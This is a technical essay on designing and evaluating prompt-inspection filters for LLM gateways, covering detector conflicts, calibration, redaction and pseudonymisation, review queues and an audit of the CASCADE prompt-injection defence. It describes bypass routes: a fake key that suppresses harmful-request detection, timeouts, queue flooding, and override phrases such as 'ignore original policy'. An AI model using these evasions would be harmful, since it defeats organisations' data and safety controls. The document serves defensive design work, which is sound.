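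Theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind most current text classifiers, partly answers the first question. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that no algorithm can determine, for every idealised transformer, whether it accepts at least one input when input length and numerical precision have no fixed limit. The problem becomes decidable if either the input length or the number of bits per number has a fixed limit. Real classifiers have both limits, so the conflict question is, strictly speaking, decidable for them.

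In practice this hardly helps, because a classifier that reads 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10²⁴⁰⁶ possible full-length inputs, far too many to try. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm's worst-case running time therefore grows doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. "Intractable" would be a better word than "undecidable", although a particular small classifier may be much easier to analyse.

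For most pairs of detectors, it is easy to guess whether both can fire on the same prompt. If someone pastes a mathematics problem and a chemistry problem into one prompt, the detectors for the two subjects will probably both fire. How often this happens matters more, and finding out requires data rather than an algorithm. An organisation can run both detectors on a sample of its prompts and count how often they fire together.

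### Forcing one winner

Liu and colleagues propose to prevent co-firing by making the detectors compete. Their method takes the similarity scores *s*₁ to *sₖ* for *k* categories and converts them with softmax:

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / (exp(*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*sₖ*/*T*))

*T* is the temperature, and a low temperature exaggerates differences between the original scores. A category counts as detected if its new score exceeds a threshold. As the temperature approaches zero, each prompt goes to the category with the nearest centre, which divides the sphere into Voronoi regions. The embedding model needs no retraining.

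Liu and colleagues apply the formula to the tunnelling question, this time treating 0.52 and 0.89 as similarities and adding a third category at 0.31. With a temperature of 0.1, they report results of 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04. The correct values are about 0.02, 0.97 and 0.00, and no single temperature would produce the reported ones. The conclusion still holds because only science passes a threshold of 0.5 with either set of values.

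A second, more important error is in the proof of the paper's theorem. The theorem concerns temperatures approaching zero, but the proof also includes the claim that a threshold just above 1/*k* allows at most one winner at any temperature. This is true for two categories but not for three or more. With three categories, 1/*k* is about 0.33. If the similarities are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.55 and the temperature is 0.1, the new scores are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so two categories pass a threshold of 0.34. Lowering the temperature doesn't help here, because tied categories always receive equal scores.

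Requiring a score above 1/2 means at most one category can win, because two such scores would add up to more than 1. If the scores are close, there may be no winner. For example, none of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 passes, so the policy needs a default category.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores because it uses only the differences between them. A prompt with similarities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10 resembles none of the three categories closely, but at a temperature of 0.1 the first category receives 0.93. Similarities of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.60 would produce the same output.

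The software itself avoids both problems. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Partitions*, each detector first applies its own threshold. If several categories match, the router keeps the one with the highest score. If none matches, it uses a default that the administrator must name. Softmax changes the winner's reported confidence but not which category wins, so a simpler setting that omits softmax keeps the same category.

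### Topics and risks

Forcing topics to be mutually exclusive makes sense when the router has to choose one model. The tunnelling question may belong to both mathematics and science, but the router can send it to only one model, and the model for the higher-scoring topic is a sensible choice.

One prompt can contain both a live key and a request for malware, so a high score for one risk shouldn't lower the score for the other. Suppose the credentials detector returns 0.99 and the harmful-request detector returns 0.95. Softmax with a temperature of 0.1 turns these into 0.60 and 0.40. Only the credentials score exceeds the 0.5 threshold, so if the company's rule for keys is to redact them, the software masks the key and sends the malware request. An attacker could paste in a fake key to suppress the harmful-request detection. If the engine judged each score separately and applied the strictest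 action, it would deny the prompt.

Data on harmful prompts also suggests that risks overlap. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, gives about one-sixth of its risky prompts two or more labels. *SafePyramid* (2026) requires a guard to name every rule that a conversation violates.

Even topic labels can leave out too much if a system keeps only one. Semantic Router originally assigned each prompt to one of 14 subjects. vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) explains why the developers gave this up, using the example of an urgent request to review a security flaw in login code. The old router would have labelled the request "computer science" without recording its urgency. The current software allows only topic and embedding detectors in an exclusive group, and its documentation advises against grouping detections that rules need to use separately.

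One of the paper's sample policies joins a jailbreak rule and a personal data rule with an operator that requires the two conditions to be provably disjoint, although a jailbreak can easily contain someone's address. The paper also suggests exclusive groups for access rights that software infers from a person's behaviour, such as "researcher" and "medical professional". This would prevent one person from receiving both sets of permissions by accident, but a biostatistician may need both, and a tiny difference in scores would decide which set they received.

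### Explicit overlap rules and decision trees

An administrator can instead specify what should happen when two categories match. The router's validator, which checks a policy before use, helps find where this may be necessary. It warns if two topic detectors list the same category, but this check compares only names, so it can't find a calibration conflict. It also warns if two rules use the same type of detector and neither excludes the other, and suggests a guard, such as changing "science" to "science and not mathematics".

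That guard makes the policy clearer but doesn't stop the tunnelling question from going to the mathematics model. Under first match, a prompt reaches the science rule only if the mathematics rule hasn't matched, so the guard repeats what the order already implies. To change the result, an administrator needs a separate rule for "mathematics and science", placed above the other two, which could send such prompts to a physics model.

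Liu and colleagues describe another option, called tiers, in which the router considers priority first and then confidence. A company could put risk rules in the top tier and topic rules in a lower one. Among the topic rules, the router would choose science, with a confidence of 0.89, over mathematics, with 0.52.

Decision trees are a stricter way to write the policy. The paper's example checks for a jailbreak first, then for mathematics and science together, then for each alone, and ends with a default. The policy would not compile if it lacked a default or had an unreachable branch. Liu and colleagues list this feature as future work and argue that it would force policy writers to deal with overlaps.

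However, those two compiler checks wouldn't force anything of the kind. If the author leaves out the branch for mathematics and science together, the tree still has a default and every remaining branch is reachable. The example is really a priority list in a different notation. A true tree tests one verdict at a time and has a branch for each result:

| Mathematics detected? | Science detected? | Destination |
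|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Physics model |
| Yes | No | Mathematics model |
| No | Yes | Science model |
| No | No | Default model |

Here the author can't leave the overlap undecided, because the first row would be visibly empty. The table works well for a few verdicts, but each new one can double the number of rows. It also doesn't make the scores more reliable. If a tiny change in wording moves the mathematics score from 0.51 to 0.49, the prompt moves from the first row to the third.

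### Test prompts and real traffic

Test prompts can catch mistakes that checking the rules alone would miss. The policy's author lists prompts with their expected results, and the software runs them through the detectors and rules before release. Liu and colleagues include tests that send an integral to the mathematics model, quantum tunnelling to the science model, and an instruction to ignore earlier instructions to the rule that blocks jailbreaks. The quantum tunnelling test would fail under the original policy, exposing the error.

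Administrators may want to check that such tests actually run. The paper first describes sending the prompts through live detectors, but its implementation section mentions only checking that each named route exists and that no prompt is empty. These checks would not catch the tunnelling error. According to vLLM, administrators can also send test prompts through the router's dashboard and see which detectors and rules matched.

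For a prompt filter, the most useful tests are combinations and near misses. The support engineer's log could supply several:

- the email address alone
- the address and the live key
- the certificate and the live key
- the key and a request for malware
- a test key and a customer's address.

Each test case should have an expected action, and the company should rerun all the test cases whenever it changes a detector, a threshold or a rule. A new detector can change the outcome even if the rules stay the same.

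Logs show how often conflicts occur, including conflicts that no one thought to test. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring live traffic for co-firing as future work, but the company can already do this with a log of scores and verdicts. For two rules with different actions, it can count how many prompts pass both thresholds and how many of those score higher on the lower-priority rule. If 300 of 10,000 prompts match both rules and the lower-priority rule scores higher in 210 of them, the co-firing rate is 3% and soft shadowing affects 70% of the overlaps. Running new rules in shadow mode would provide the same counts before the rules affect anyone.

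### Calibrating the scores

Comparing 0.52 with 0.89 makes sense only if both scores are on the same scale. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of the prompts it scores at 0.8 belong to the category. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size.

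In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general language models on seven safety benchmarks and found that all six were overconfident. Dividing the log-odds of each model's scores by a temperature chosen for that model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

If two detectors need different temperatures, calibration can change which one has the higher score. Suppose one needs a temperature of 4 and returns 0.95, while another needs 2 and returns 0.90. After correction, the scores are 0.68 and 0.75, so the second detector's score is now higher. For a single detector, this correction never changes how prompts rank, and it leaves verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Other thresholds need to be adjusted along with the scores to keep verdicts the same.

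A low temperature, such as the exclusive group's 0.1, has the opposite effect and turns small differences between scores into large ones. The tunnelling question's 0.97 for science is therefore useful for picking a winner, but it is not a 97% probability that the question is about science.

Guards that classify well don't necessarily have reliable scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guards it tested, but that their confidence is less reliable than that of its own guard. Conversely, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful content.

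Calibration can't restore information that a detector has lost. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature parameter reduced it to 1.5%. For a guard that wrote out its reasoning, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1. If two such detectors both return 1, the administrator can't use their scores to choose between them and needs a rule instead.

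Calibration also depends on the prompts used for it. Half of Hu's test items are harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary office traffic. Suppose 80% of the prompts that score 0.80 on such a balanced set are harmful. If the detector then runs on traffic in which 1% of prompts are harmful, and harmful and harmless prompts otherwise look the same as before, only about 4% of the prompts with that score will be harmful. A company that wants to compare scores across detectors should therefore calibrate them on its own prompts, and recalibrate when the mix of prompts changes.

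## What each action does: allow, log, redact, review and deny

After the policy engine chooses an action, other software has to carry it out. The engine sometimes chooses wrongly, so it matters how much harm each mistake does and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Action | What the outside model receives | Cost of a wrong decision | Can the organisation undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The original prompt | A leak, or help with something harmful | No, though it can revoke a leaked key |
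| Log | The original prompt | As for allow, plus another copy of the text | Only by deleting the copy |
| Warn | The original prompt, if the user confirms | An interruption, or a leak if the user ignores it | Not after the user confirms |
| Redact | The prompt with labels or gaps | A worse answer | Yes, by sending the original |
| Pseudonymise | The prompt with realistic substitutes | A wrong answer that looks right | Yes, if someone notices |
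| Use an internal model | Nothing | Possibly a weaker answer | Yes |
| Review | Nothing until a person approves | A delay, and a colleague reads the text | Not the reading |
| Deny | Nothing | Interrupted work | Yes, the user can try again |

A wrong "allow" is usually the costliest mistake, because nobody can recall a prompt from a provider's servers. Let *p* be the probability that a detection is correct, *L* the cost of letting a real one through, and *D* the cost of stopping a harmless prompt. Denying is cheaper on average than allowing when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or

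*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If a leaked key costs $200 of staff time to replace and a wrong denial costs $5, the company should deny any prompt with more than a 5/205 (about 2.4%) chance of containing a key. But many of those denials would be wrong, and the formula doesn't account for frustrated users switching to a private phone. Redacting the suspected key is better than allowing or denying the prompt, since the model rarely needs the key.

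### Log and warn

Logging is most useful for credentials, since a security team that finds a key in the log an hour later can still revoke it. For personal data, the log can only show whose information left the company.

A warning holds the prompt until the user confirms or edits it, as SafeGPT does for medium-risk findings. Users can often distinguish a 16-digit card number from an order number more reliably than the detector can. Warnings work well against accidents, such as a key buried in a long log, but badly against people who knowingly break a rule, as nearly half of employees in the KPMG survey admitted doing. People also learn to click through warnings that appear too often.

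### PayPal's gateway

PayPal's gateway offers three data actions at a large scale. Sasidharan and colleagues report that in September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business use cases, handling millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. It inspects data only for use cases whose data classification requires it, so these totals don't show how many prompts it inspects.

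For those use cases, the gateway combines pattern rules with a detection model that PayPal runs itself, so inspection finishes before any text reaches a provider. Each use case has its own data policy, because use cases differ in how sensitive their data is and how many false alarms are acceptable. The policy can block the request, redact the sensitive parts, or replace each value with a realistic substitute in the same format. When it substitutes values, the gateway holds the originals during the request and puts them back into the response.

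In the paper, PayPal uses Rego policies to control which models people may use, how much they may spend and how fast they may send requests. Rego is the rule language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. The warnings users receive, such as an email at 90% of an allowance, are also about budgets. The paper is therefore good evidence for running a rule engine at scale, but not for writing content rules in Rego.

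The gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds of latency, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, at more than 2,200 requests per second. The benchmark covered the core request path, listed as authenticating the caller, finding the model, obtaining the provider's credential and rewriting the request. That list doesn't include data inspection. The measurement also stops when the provider's response begins, so it excludes restoring the original values. Sasidharan and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the detection model, and they say it reduces exposure but doesn't prevent every leak.

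### Redaction and the tasks it spoils

Redaction fails when the answer depends on the hidden value. In PayPal's example, a model can't apply an age rule to a masked date.

The form of the label matters too. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o mini stories that require several steps of reasoning, with names and places treated in different ways:

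| Treatment of "London" | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.73 |
| Numbered label, such as "LOC-1" | 0.70 |
| Category only, such as "[CITY]" | 0.58 |
| Fixed marker, such as "[REDACTED]" | 0.52 |

Numbered labels work better than a plain "[REDACTED]" because they keep different people and places distinct. If every character in a story is "[REDACTED]", the reader can't tell who did what. But numbered labels still hide the size and order of values. One question gave the euro's price as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today and asked what had happened to it. When labels replaced the two prices, the model answered that the euro had lost value. Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't improve its scores.

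Replacing text with numbered labels cut GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test of answering questions from retrieved documents. A company would probably see a smaller drop, because the tool in the study masked far more than personal data, including "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. The five models tested are also old, and newer ones may handle labels better, but no model can compare prices that have been removed from the prompt.

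Other evidence on redaction is mixed. *Redakto* (2026) reports that anonymised texts kept most of their usefulness in most cases. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt 75% to 80% of the time. Both results can be right, since a judge may prefer an answer that is only slightly more specific.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, says in its training material that it has disabled masking for AI agents but still offers it for features such as suggested service replies. It made the change because masking often hid details that the agents needed. Turning on masking also limits every model to 65,536 tokens of context, even models that accept more, according to Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API*.

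### Pseudonymisation

Realistic substitutes keep a prompt readable. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a system that creates them on the user's device. It encrypts the digits of a card or phone number into other digits with the same layout, and the same key decrypts them. For names and places, it uses a keyed hash to pick a substitute from a list and stores the pair locally, because a hash can't be reversed. The keys change with each session, so the provider can't link a customer's sessions by matching substitutes.

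The software can restore only the values that the model repeats. With three small models, between 42% and 80% of the substitutes appeared in the answers, and the software restored all of those correctly. A value that the model changes may stay wrong, so if the model reduces a substitute name to its initials, the user may see the wrong initials. A leftover substitute is harder to spot than a leftover label because it looks like a real name.

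A substitute value can have the same format as the original but lose its other properties. Only 8.5% of the substitute card numbers passed the Luhn check, close to the 10% expected by chance. A model asked to check the substitutes would therefore reject most real customers' cards.

The problem is clearest with dates. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested four ways of replacing dates on 97 documents with two dates each. The last column shows how often the model correctly placed events in the past or future. The limited shift keeps past dates in the past and future dates in the future, but it typically moved dates by only about 34 days and left 11 documents unchanged.

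| Treatment | Order kept | Computed date correct | Past or future correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 100% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Each date replaced separately | 53.6% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| All dates shifted equally | 100% | 97.9% | 5.2% |
| All dates shifted equally, within limits | 97.9% | 94.8% | 75.3% |
| All dates and today's date shifted equally | 100% | 97.9% | 77.3% |

Pseudonymisation alone therefore doesn't ensure that the model applies PayPal's age rule correctly. Suppose a customer was born on 14 March 2009 and applies on 1 December 2026, aged 17. If the filter replaces the birth date with one in 1987, the model will treat the customer as an adult and approve the application. Masking the birth date would at least have made it clear that the date was missing. Moving both dates forward by 2,224 days gives a birth date of 16 April 2015 and an application date of 2 January 2033,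 so the customer is still 17. A simpler solution is for the software that sends the prompt to calculate the age and include only "under 18".

Labels and substitutes protect only the values that the detector finds. Veil-Then-Reveal left 2.9% of personal values visible in synthetic documents but 27.0% in PUPA, a set of prompts taken from real conversations.

Redaction is more likely to miss a sensitive value in a long document, which usually contains more of them. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested five open tools on synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries. The best existing tool left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the British documents, which contained about 26 sensitive values each. A tool that hides each value with a probability of 97% would still leak at least one in 55% of documents with 26 values, if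 its misses were independent. Beskorovainyi's own tool leaked in only 0.2% of the British documents, but he developed it on documents from the same generator.

Restoration can also fail. In 760 answers about the British documents, Beskorovainyi's tool left only one label unrestored. In Russian, where names change their endings, it correctly restored only 94.6% of name labels with the worse of two models. Models also invent labels that no software can restore, such as "[ORG_2]" in a reply about a document that names no second organisation.

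### Choosing a treatment for each item

A filter can also treat each item in a prompt differently. Yang, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *PromptPET*, aim to stop chatbot providers from building advertising profiles of their users. A language model on the user's own machine finds the sensitive items and scores each from 0 to 1 for how much the answer depends on it. It then applies the first matching rule from a list of 21, which another model wrote and revised over 20 rounds. Shortened, some of the rules are:

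| Rule | Item | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A secret or internal address in a long block of pasted code or logs | Redact |
| 5 | A programming language that is only background to the question | Generalise |
| 7 | The exact model or year in marketing copy | Replace |
| 20 | The main topic of the question | Add a decoy |
| 21 | Anything else | Add a decoy |

A decoy keeps the true item and adds a false one beside it. For example, a user who asks for a therapist also asks for a dentist, and the software discards the answer about the dentist. The software recovered the right answer 97.6% of the time.

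Yang, Iqbal and colleagues tested this on 2,182 real prompts. The privacy score measures how much the profile GPT-4.1 infers from the treated prompt differs from the original profile. The utility score measures how much of the original answer remains.

| Treatment | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Redact every item | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Replace every item | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Generalise every item | 0.70 | 0.65 |
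| Add a decoy for every item | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| PromptPET's rules | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The rules clearly beat redaction. They added a decoy for 84.8% of items, and their results barely differ from adding one every time. They help more at lighter settings, where the system leaves the most important items unchanged and generalising works slightly better than adding decoys.

Decoys are also the wrong default for a company. They can confuse an advertiser, but a live key still works with a false key beside it. A password in a one-line question falls outside rule 3, so the decoy rules would probably apply and leave it in the prompt. A company could still apply ordered rules to each item, with redaction as the default. It would also need a faster system, because PromptPET adds a median of 11.6 seconds to each prompt.

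### Using an internal model

When a task needs the real values, the organisation can send the prompt to a model on its own servers, as vLLM Semantic Router allows. That model can apply the age rule to the true date, but the organisation has to pay for the hardware and may get weaker answers. PayPal runs open-weight models inside its private network, although its three data actions don't include moving a sensitive prompt to one of them.

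### Review as a queue

A referred prompt waits until a person decides, and the wait depends on how many prompts are referred, how long each takes to review and how many reviewers are on duty. Suppose a company's employees send 20,000 prompts in an eight-hour day and the rules refer 1% of them. That makes 200 referrals a day, or 25 an hour. At four minutes each, they need 100 minutes of review every hour, so one reviewer can't keep up.

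The standard queueing model assumes that prompts arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the average. It gives these results:

| Share referred | Reviewers | Time each is busy | Average wait before review | Waits over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2 | 83% | 9.1 minutes | 22% |
| 1.0% | 3 | 56% | 0.9 minutes | 0.2% |
| 1.2% | 2 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |
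| 1.2% | 3 | 67% | 1.8 minutes | 1.0% |

A third reviewer would cut the average wait by 90%, although each reviewer would be idle 44% of the time. With only two, slightly lowering one detector's threshold could raise referrals from 1.0% to 1.2%, which is more than the team could handle. Real prompts arrive in bursts, so actual waits would probably be longer.

The company has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a prompt in time. With two reviewers and a 15-minute limit, about 43 of the 200 daily referrals would expire. The software shouldn't let them through, because anyone could then bypass review by flooding the queue and waiting. Denying them is safe, but those users would wait 15 minutes only to be refused. If the only concern is personal data, the software can redact the prompt or send it to an internal model instead. It should also tell users how long the wait will be, particularly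 at night, when no reviewer is working.

### Deny

A denial should usually tell the user what to change. Morpht's *Protecting PII in Drupal AI* (2026) describes filters for Australian government websites. When the filters stop a prompt, the site does not send it to the model and shows the user a message, such as one asking them to remove personal information.

Morpht's sample patterns, which it calls illustrative and advises testing, can also cause wrong denials. The pattern for Australian tax file numbers matches any eight or nine digits in a row, so a visitor who types a nine-digit case number could be asked to remove personal information that isn't there. A message that quotes the matched text would at least let the visitor see the error.

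Detailed messages are less suitable for harmful requests, because they help an attacker reword the prompt. PayPal's gateway handles a similar problem with restricted models by giving the same "not found or not available" response for a forbidden model and a nonexistent one. It logs the real reason for operators to see.

### When a check fails

A detector can crash or run out of time, and PayPal's designers chose a response for each kind of failure:

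| Failure | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| A data check can't finish | Doesn't send the request |
| The service that controls access is down | Rejects the request |
| The service that collects metrics is down | Lets traffic continue |
| A new policy fails to load | Keeps the last working policy |
| The policy is invalid at start-up | Refuses to start |

The gateway fails closed for access and data protection, and fails open for telemetry, the measurements operators use to monitor it. This is sensible because losing some measurements harms no one, but if a filter let prompts through whenever it timed out, people could bypass it by sending prompts that make it time out.

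A system that fails closed blocks prompts whenever its detector is down, so the service can be no more reliable than the detector. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A detector that worked 99.9% of the time would block users for almost nine hours a year. An organisation can reduce this downtime by running spare detectors or sending prompts to an internal model during an outage.

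### What logs and review queues keep

A filter that denies a prompt and then stores it creates another copy of the text it was protecting. Morpht warns that a website may also keep prompts in its conversation history. The safest log leaves out the prompt and records the time, the user, the rule, the action and the type of data found. It also shouldn't contain a plain hash of a short identifier, because a computer can quickly hash all one billion nine-digit numbers to find a match.

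PayPal's usage records follow much of this approach. They contain the caller, model, token counts, cost and outcome, but no prompt text. The metrics service processes copies of requests and responses without storing their content. The gateway also logs data-protection events for security monitoring and audit.

Cleaning text for a log takes time, so GitLab's *Proposal* suggests writing the log after the user has received the response. However, this can lose records. PayPal first sent its usage events through an in-memory queue and silently lost some when the queue filled up, a server shut down or a user disconnected early. It then moved the main record to the proxy's own access log, which also covers rejected and interrupted requests.

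Reviewers need to see more of a prompt than a log contains, but they don't always need the unmasked original. The review queue can show the masked prompt first, reveal the original only when a reviewer asks for it, and record who asked. It should delete the text soon after the decision.

The GDPR applies to personal data in logs and review queues. It sets no fixed retention period, but an organisation may keep the data only as long as the purpose for collecting it requires. A company might therefore keep prompt text for days and the record of decisions, without the text, for longer. The organisation must also limit access to the data and tell people what it collects. Employees can ask for a copy of the data about them, including data in prompt logs.

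Inspecting employees' prompts is also a form of staff monitoring. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because employees aren't really free to refuse, so they need another legal basis. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, the GDPR requires the employer to first complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and safeguards. National employment law may add further conditions. A log collected to stop leaks shouldn't later be used to measure how hard people work.

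### Shadow mode and gradual enforcement

In shadow mode, the software records what a new rule would have done but doesn't enforce it. PayPal introduces its access and spending rules this way. Tracking is always on, while a separate switch controls enforcement for everyone or for a single pilot group. If a spending rule fails with an error in shadow mode, the gateway records the error and lets the request through, but once enforcement is on, the same error blocks the request.

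A company can roll out content rules the same way. It can run a new rule in shadow mode for a few weeks, read a sample of the matches, and correct the threshold. It can then show warnings, enforce the rule for one department, and extend it to everyone if complaints stay manageable. The shadow results also show what share of prompts the rule would send to review, so the company can calculate how many reviewers it needs before it makes anyone wait for a review.

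Shadow mode doesn't block anything, so it can't show how people will react to a block, for example by rewriting the prompt or switching to a private phone. It also lets every leak that the new rule detects leave the company. For live credentials, a company should therefore start redacting at once and use shadow mode only for uncertain matches.

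## Measuring how well a system works

An evaluation of prompt inspection can measure how well each detector classifies prompts, whether the policy engine chooses the right action, and what the user receives after the language model answers. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

For example, a test of the detectors alone would have recorded four correct verdicts on the support engineer's prompt, but under first match the company's original rules sent the live key to a colleague.

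Rules also change error rates. If a rule requires verdicts from two detectors, and each independently catches 95% of its cases, the rule applies to only about 90% of the prompts it should. Even a correct denial achieves little if the model would have refused the request anyway.

### Rare events

Most prompts contain nothing that a filter should stop, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If π is the share of prompts that contain a credential, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

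precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts contain a real credential, close to the rate in the WildCode conversations, and the detector's recall is 95%.

| False-positive rate | Credentials caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

The detector in the first row would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the prompts contained credentials. A published precision figure therefore means little unless readers also know the share of positive cases in the test set.

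The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. If it redacts suspected keys, most of the 9,990 wrongly flagged users will hardly notice. If it refers the prompts to a person, reviewing all 10,940 at four minutes each would take about 730 hours.

False alarms also add up across detectors. Four independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, together flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, of harmless prompts. The total would be 1% if they all flagged the same harmless prompts and 4% if no two flagged the same one. To keep the total near 1%, each independent detector needs a rate of about 0.25%.

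A small test can't establish a very low false-positive rate. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a filter for unauthorised requests to web applications, reports no false alarms in 1,732 legitimate requests, but the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is still 0.22%, or 2,200 false alarms per million requests. As a rule of thumb, a test with no false alarms in *n* harmless prompts gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts with no false alarms. Small tests also leave recall uncertain. If a detector catches 95 of 100 credentials, its true recall could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

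### The CASCADE audit

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* shows how much a result can depend on choices that evaluations rarely state. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audit their own filter, CASCADE, and correct several claims from earlier versions of the paper. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way for language models to use outside tools, and CASCADE checks the text involved for malicious instructions. It combines pattern matching, a similarity search and an optional review by a local Llama 3 model. It can allow a text, refer it to a person or deny it.

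The test set has 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious. The table compares the rule engine alone, the full pipeline without the review model, and the pipeline with it.

| | Rules alone | Pipeline | Pipeline and review model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 2,784 | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Referred | 0 | 3,424 | 1,932 |
| Denied | 2,216 | 51 | 1,543 |
| False-positive rate, counting referrals | 6.05% | 11.70% | 11.70% |
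| False-positive rate, denials only | 6.05% | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Recall, counting referrals | 61.05% | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| Recall, denials only | 61.05% | 0.80% | 42.28% |

Without the review model, the pipeline has a recall of 94.77% under one definition and a false-positive rate of 1.51% under a different one. Neither figure measures the share of texts it sent to a person, which was 68.5%.

That 68.5% doesn't predict the workload in ordinary use, because 70% of the texts are attacks. The pipeline referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or 10.2%, which is still ten times the rate in the earlier queueing example. At 10.2%, a company with 20,000 prompts a day would need to review about 2,000 of them.

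### Wrappers that give away the answer

About two thirds of the test texts consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as a few lines about a tool call. Four of the wrappers appear only around malicious texts and contain attack phrases, such as "ignore original policy". The fifth is neutral and appears only around harmless texts. A rule that checks only the wrapper catches 72.84% of the attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's rule engine, which has 93 patterns, catches 61.05% with 92 false alarms.

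Nearly every wrapped text also appears in the test set without its wrapper, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the pipeline's decisions on the same text in both forms:

| | Flagged alone | Flagged in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts (747 pairs) | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Malicious texts (2,493 pairs) | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The wrappers raise the pipeline's measured recall and lower its false-positive rate. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, its recall is 85.84% and its false-positive rate is 21.13%. These figures are a better guide to how it would perform on new text, but they are probably still too favourable because the developers built and tuned CASCADE with the same data. The developers read eight of the false alarms and found that four were ordinary requests, including one about repairing a cracked pipe.

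The similarity search was also tested partly on its own reference examples. It compares each text with these examples, and 73% of the distinct ones appear word for word in the test set. Among malicious texts without wrappers, recall was 92.41% for those in the reference set and 83.18% for the rest.

A company could easily build a misleading test by pasting fake keys into a few invented support tickets and using real emails as the harmless cases. The harmless cases should include the same tickets with order numbers and file hashes in place of the keys, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising the tickets.

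### What the software actually ran

The audit also compares CASCADE's documentation with its records of individual decisions, and finds that the pipeline contains a different rule engine from the one tested alone. This engine alone would have flagged 52.66% of harmless texts, but the later stages cut this to 11.70%, so a poor detector can contribute to a much better decision. Comparing the first two columns of the results doesn't show what the similarity search added, because the rules also changed.

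According to the documentation, the pipeline denies a text when its score reaches a fixed threshold. That rule denied 24 texts, all among the first 48 of the run. One component used different thresholds during a 50-request warm-up, so the pipeline denied 12 malicious texts early on but only referred them when they appeared again later.

The other 27 denials came from a check designed for the model's answers, which the pipeline ran on the first 100 characters of the input. Words such as "password" trigger this check, so it denied a question about resetting a forgotten password. It caused all 23 denials of harmless texts.

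The threshold for referrals was hard to establish. The released code contained four candidates: 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. The decision records suggest it was 0.36, but the deployment files set it to 0.42. The software didn't log the score it used for each decision, so nobody could check the decisions afterwards.

### A second model as reviewer

CASCADE's review model examined 1,628 texts, about a third of the total, and took 2.5 seconds for each. It denied 1,492 texts that would otherwise have been referred to a person, 1,443 of them correctly. This cut the share of texts waiting for a person from 68.5% to 38.6% and raised the precision of denials from 54.90% to 95.33%. However, the number of harmless texts denied rose from 23 to 72, and throughput fell from 83.6 requests per second to 1.2.

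The model could make decisions stricter but never made one more lenient. Its output was "allow" for 93 texts, but a safeguard in the policy kept all of them in review. It had classified 90 of these as not malicious, and allowing those 90 would have cleared 57 harmless texts and let 33 attacks through. The model also gave different verdicts on identical texts in 23 of 360 groups, even with its randomness setting at zero.

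*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement at eBay. A fast detector decided the clear cases and sent uncertain ones to GPT-5.5. The test used 47,611 prompts, 88% of them injection attacks. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each of the three detectors tested had to send over 91.8% of prompts to GPT-5.5. The combined systems still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless prompts.

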